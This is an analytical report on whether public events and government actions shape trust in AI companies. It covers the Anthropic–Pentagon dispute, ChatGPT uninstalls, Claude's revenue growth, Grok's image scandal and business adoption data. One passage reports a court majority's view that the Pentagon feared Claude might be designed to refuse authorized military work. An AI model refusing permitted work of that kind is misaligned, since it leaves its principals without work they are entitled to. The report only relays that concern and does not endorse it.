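These percentages make the damage to OpenAI look worse than it was. Lee doesn't give the number of removals, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. By Sunday, ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of Saturday's fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Its worldwide daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

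Claude's lead in downloads was also short. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT then led every day until the report came out in June. But the gap stayed much narrower than before. Removals of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, more than a week after the deal, at about three times their average level.

Claude's gains in paying customers lasted longer. The research firm Indagari analysed card payments by about 28 million American consumers and found that Claude's paying customers and revenue grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. According to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), growth continued after a spike in sign-ups in March.

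Payments through phone apps grew even faster. 鞭牛士Bianews' *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026) gives estimates from another analytics firm, AppMagic. Claude's app earned about 3 cents for every dollar ChatGPT's app earned in January, and 31 cents in July. ChatGPT's app revenue still grew by 28% over those months, to $312.2 million in July, so its paying customers didn't leave in large numbers.

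### What else could explain Claude's growth

Claude was already rising in the American App Store before the dispute. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, two days before Hegseth set his deadline. Earlier that month, Anthropic had advertised Claude at the Super Bowl as an assistant without adverts (Nelson, 2026, *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%*). Anthropic's American advertising spending in the first quarter was almost 13 times what it was a year earlier. OpenAI's spending grew about ninefold, so neither company was relying on its reputation alone.

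Anthropic also made switching easier on the Friday of the deadline by introducing a feature that simplified importing a user's history from other chatbots, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Anthropic told CNN that sign-ups had reached a record that week, but that figure doesn't show how many people signed up because they admired the refusal and how many because they had seen an advert or wanted to try the new feature.

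The dispute is almost certainly why so many people removed ChatGPT on one particular Saturday and left it one-star reviews, since none of these other factors explains that. It is much harder to estimate how much the dispute contributed to Claude's later growth. Claude's worldwide downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and fell to 18 million in May, while revenue kept rising, according to Nelson. The dispute may have brought in people who then paid because they liked the product, but many others would probably have come anyway.

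Some people may also have been protesting against the Trump administration. Someone who deletes an app to make a political point hasn't necessarily decided that the rival's app is safer.

### Was the refusal a costly signal?

Anthropic's refusal is closer to a costly signal than most things AI companies do. It gave up a large contract, and the supply chain designation threatened much more. At a hearing in March, the company's lawyer said that over 100 business customers had expressed doubts about staying with it and that a financial firm had paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. He was urging the court to act quickly, so he had reason to stress the damage. But Kahn had also expected the designation to slow Anthropic's growth, and the company couldn't have been sure in February that consumers would make up for the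 lost business.

In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, the refusal is evidence of integrity, because Anthropic kept to its stated limits when doing so was expensive. It may also be evidence of benevolence. Government tests rarely provide such evidence, which may be why a contract dispute affected users in a way that no test is known to have done. The refusal is not evidence of ability, because it did not change how likely Claude was to give bad advice or help a hacker.

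In Pfeuffer's study, the grades changed people's opinions of products but not of brands. In the Pentagon dispute, people apparently changed their minds about the companies without learning anything new about the products. Certification and corporate conduct may therefore build different kinds of trust, although the comparison is loose and the brands in Pfeuffer's study were imaginary.

The signal was also less clear than it looked that weekend. According to Hendrix, by 4 March the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had reopened talks with the Pentagon, and the Washington Post was reporting that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran. Neither report shows that Anthropic gave up its limits, but people who joined because they thought it had cut its ties with the military had misunderstood its position.

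A similar refusal would be weaker evidence next time that a company cares about more than sales, because other companies have now seen that defying the government can be good publicity. AppMagic estimated Claude's app revenue at $97.2 million for July alone, nearly half the maximum value of the lost contract, though most of that money may have had nothing to do with the dispute.

### A scandal that did not visibly hurt Grok

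In January 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal because users of the social network X had got it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations.

Grok's growth suggests that users do not reliably punish companies for causing harm. In early February, Fortune (2026) reported figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that Grok's share of the chatbot app market had risen from 1.6% a year earlier to 15.2%, its highest so far. Grok's users were still spending in May, when the app earned more per download than Claude, which earned $5.07, according to Nelson.

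These numbers show no sign of an exodus from Grok like the one from ChatGPT four weeks later. But a comparison with the previous year could hide a fall that lasted a week or two, and Grok might have grown faster without the scandal. The publicity may also have attracted people who wanted to make such images.

One possible reason is that most of the victims weren't the people using Grok. American ChatGPT users could imagine mass surveillance happening to them, especially if they had told the chatbot about their health or their marriage. xAI had also marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so people who cared most about safeguards may never have used it. And while angry ChatGPT users could switch to Claude, no competitor was in the news that week for refusing to do what Grok had done.

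### What business customers paid for

The payments company Ramp tracks how many of its business customers pay for each developer's AI. Its reports cover January (*Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026), February (*How did Anthropic do it?*) and April (*Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). The March figures and OpenAI's February figure below are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

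| Share of businesses paying | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Anthropic's gain in February was its largest up to then, but the dispute reached a crisis only on the second-last day of the month, so it can explain very little of that gain. Anthropic gained even more in March, but OpenAI's share also rose slightly that month, and it should have fallen if businesses had been boycotting the company. Ramp's customers aren't a representative sample of all businesses, and its figures show what they bought but not why.

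Cost seems to have mattered more than trust to some large buyers. *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Philippe Rambach, the chief AI officer of Schneider Electric, as saying that his company could often use "relatively cheap models". JPMorgan stopped its Hong Kong staff from using Claude because of Anthropic's licensing terms. Neither company mentioned a safety record or an outside test. Two examples can't show that no buyer cares about these, and many business customers insist on SOC 2 audits. But there is no good public evidence yet that an AI developer has won or lost business customers because of its models' safety evaluation results.

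On 17 March, major partners and business customers said that they weren't changing their contracts despite the supply chain designation, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026). This is compatible with the lawyer's account a week earlier, since a worried customer may ask questions and still stay. Defence contractors had less choice, because the Pentagon could bar them from using Claude in their work for it.

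### Official verdicts and users' choices

When the American government publicly called an AI company a danger to national security, many consumers responded by downloading its app. A government's disapproval can evidently make a company's product more appealing to people who distrust that government, and its approval might put the same people off.

The designation wasn't based on a technical test, and consumers had good reason to doubt it. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably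 feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized military work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Refusing such work is not what most chatbot users mean by unsafe.

A second government action, in June, had more to do with what the models could do. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the order followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and fears about hacking and Chinese access.

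The Next Web wrote later that month that the clash seemed to have helped Claude with consumers, but the card data in the article stop in mid-May, so they can't show that. AppMagic later estimated that Claude's app revenue was 8.8% higher in July than in June and its downloads were 3.5% lower. The order doesn't seem to have driven paying customers away, but it is a poor test of whether they believed the government, because they lost the two models whatever they thought of the danger.

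No known published usage data show people moving towards or away from an AI product because of a government test result. Analysts may not have looked for this effect, and they have had few published results to study. The idea that a good result would win customers, and so push rivals to seek one, is therefore still a prediction.

The Pentagon dispute suggests that such a result is unlikely to have a similar effect by itself. The dispute was widely covered, people could understand it without technical knowledge, and they could download a well-known alternative for free. A report that a model completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack has none of these advantages.

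Analysts could start testing the prediction with AISI's December report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They could compare how ChatGPT uninstalls and business payments to OpenAI changed after 1 December with how the same figures changed for Claude and Gemini. They would have to allow for other OpenAI news, including that it opened its personal agents to cheaper subscriptions on 2 December.
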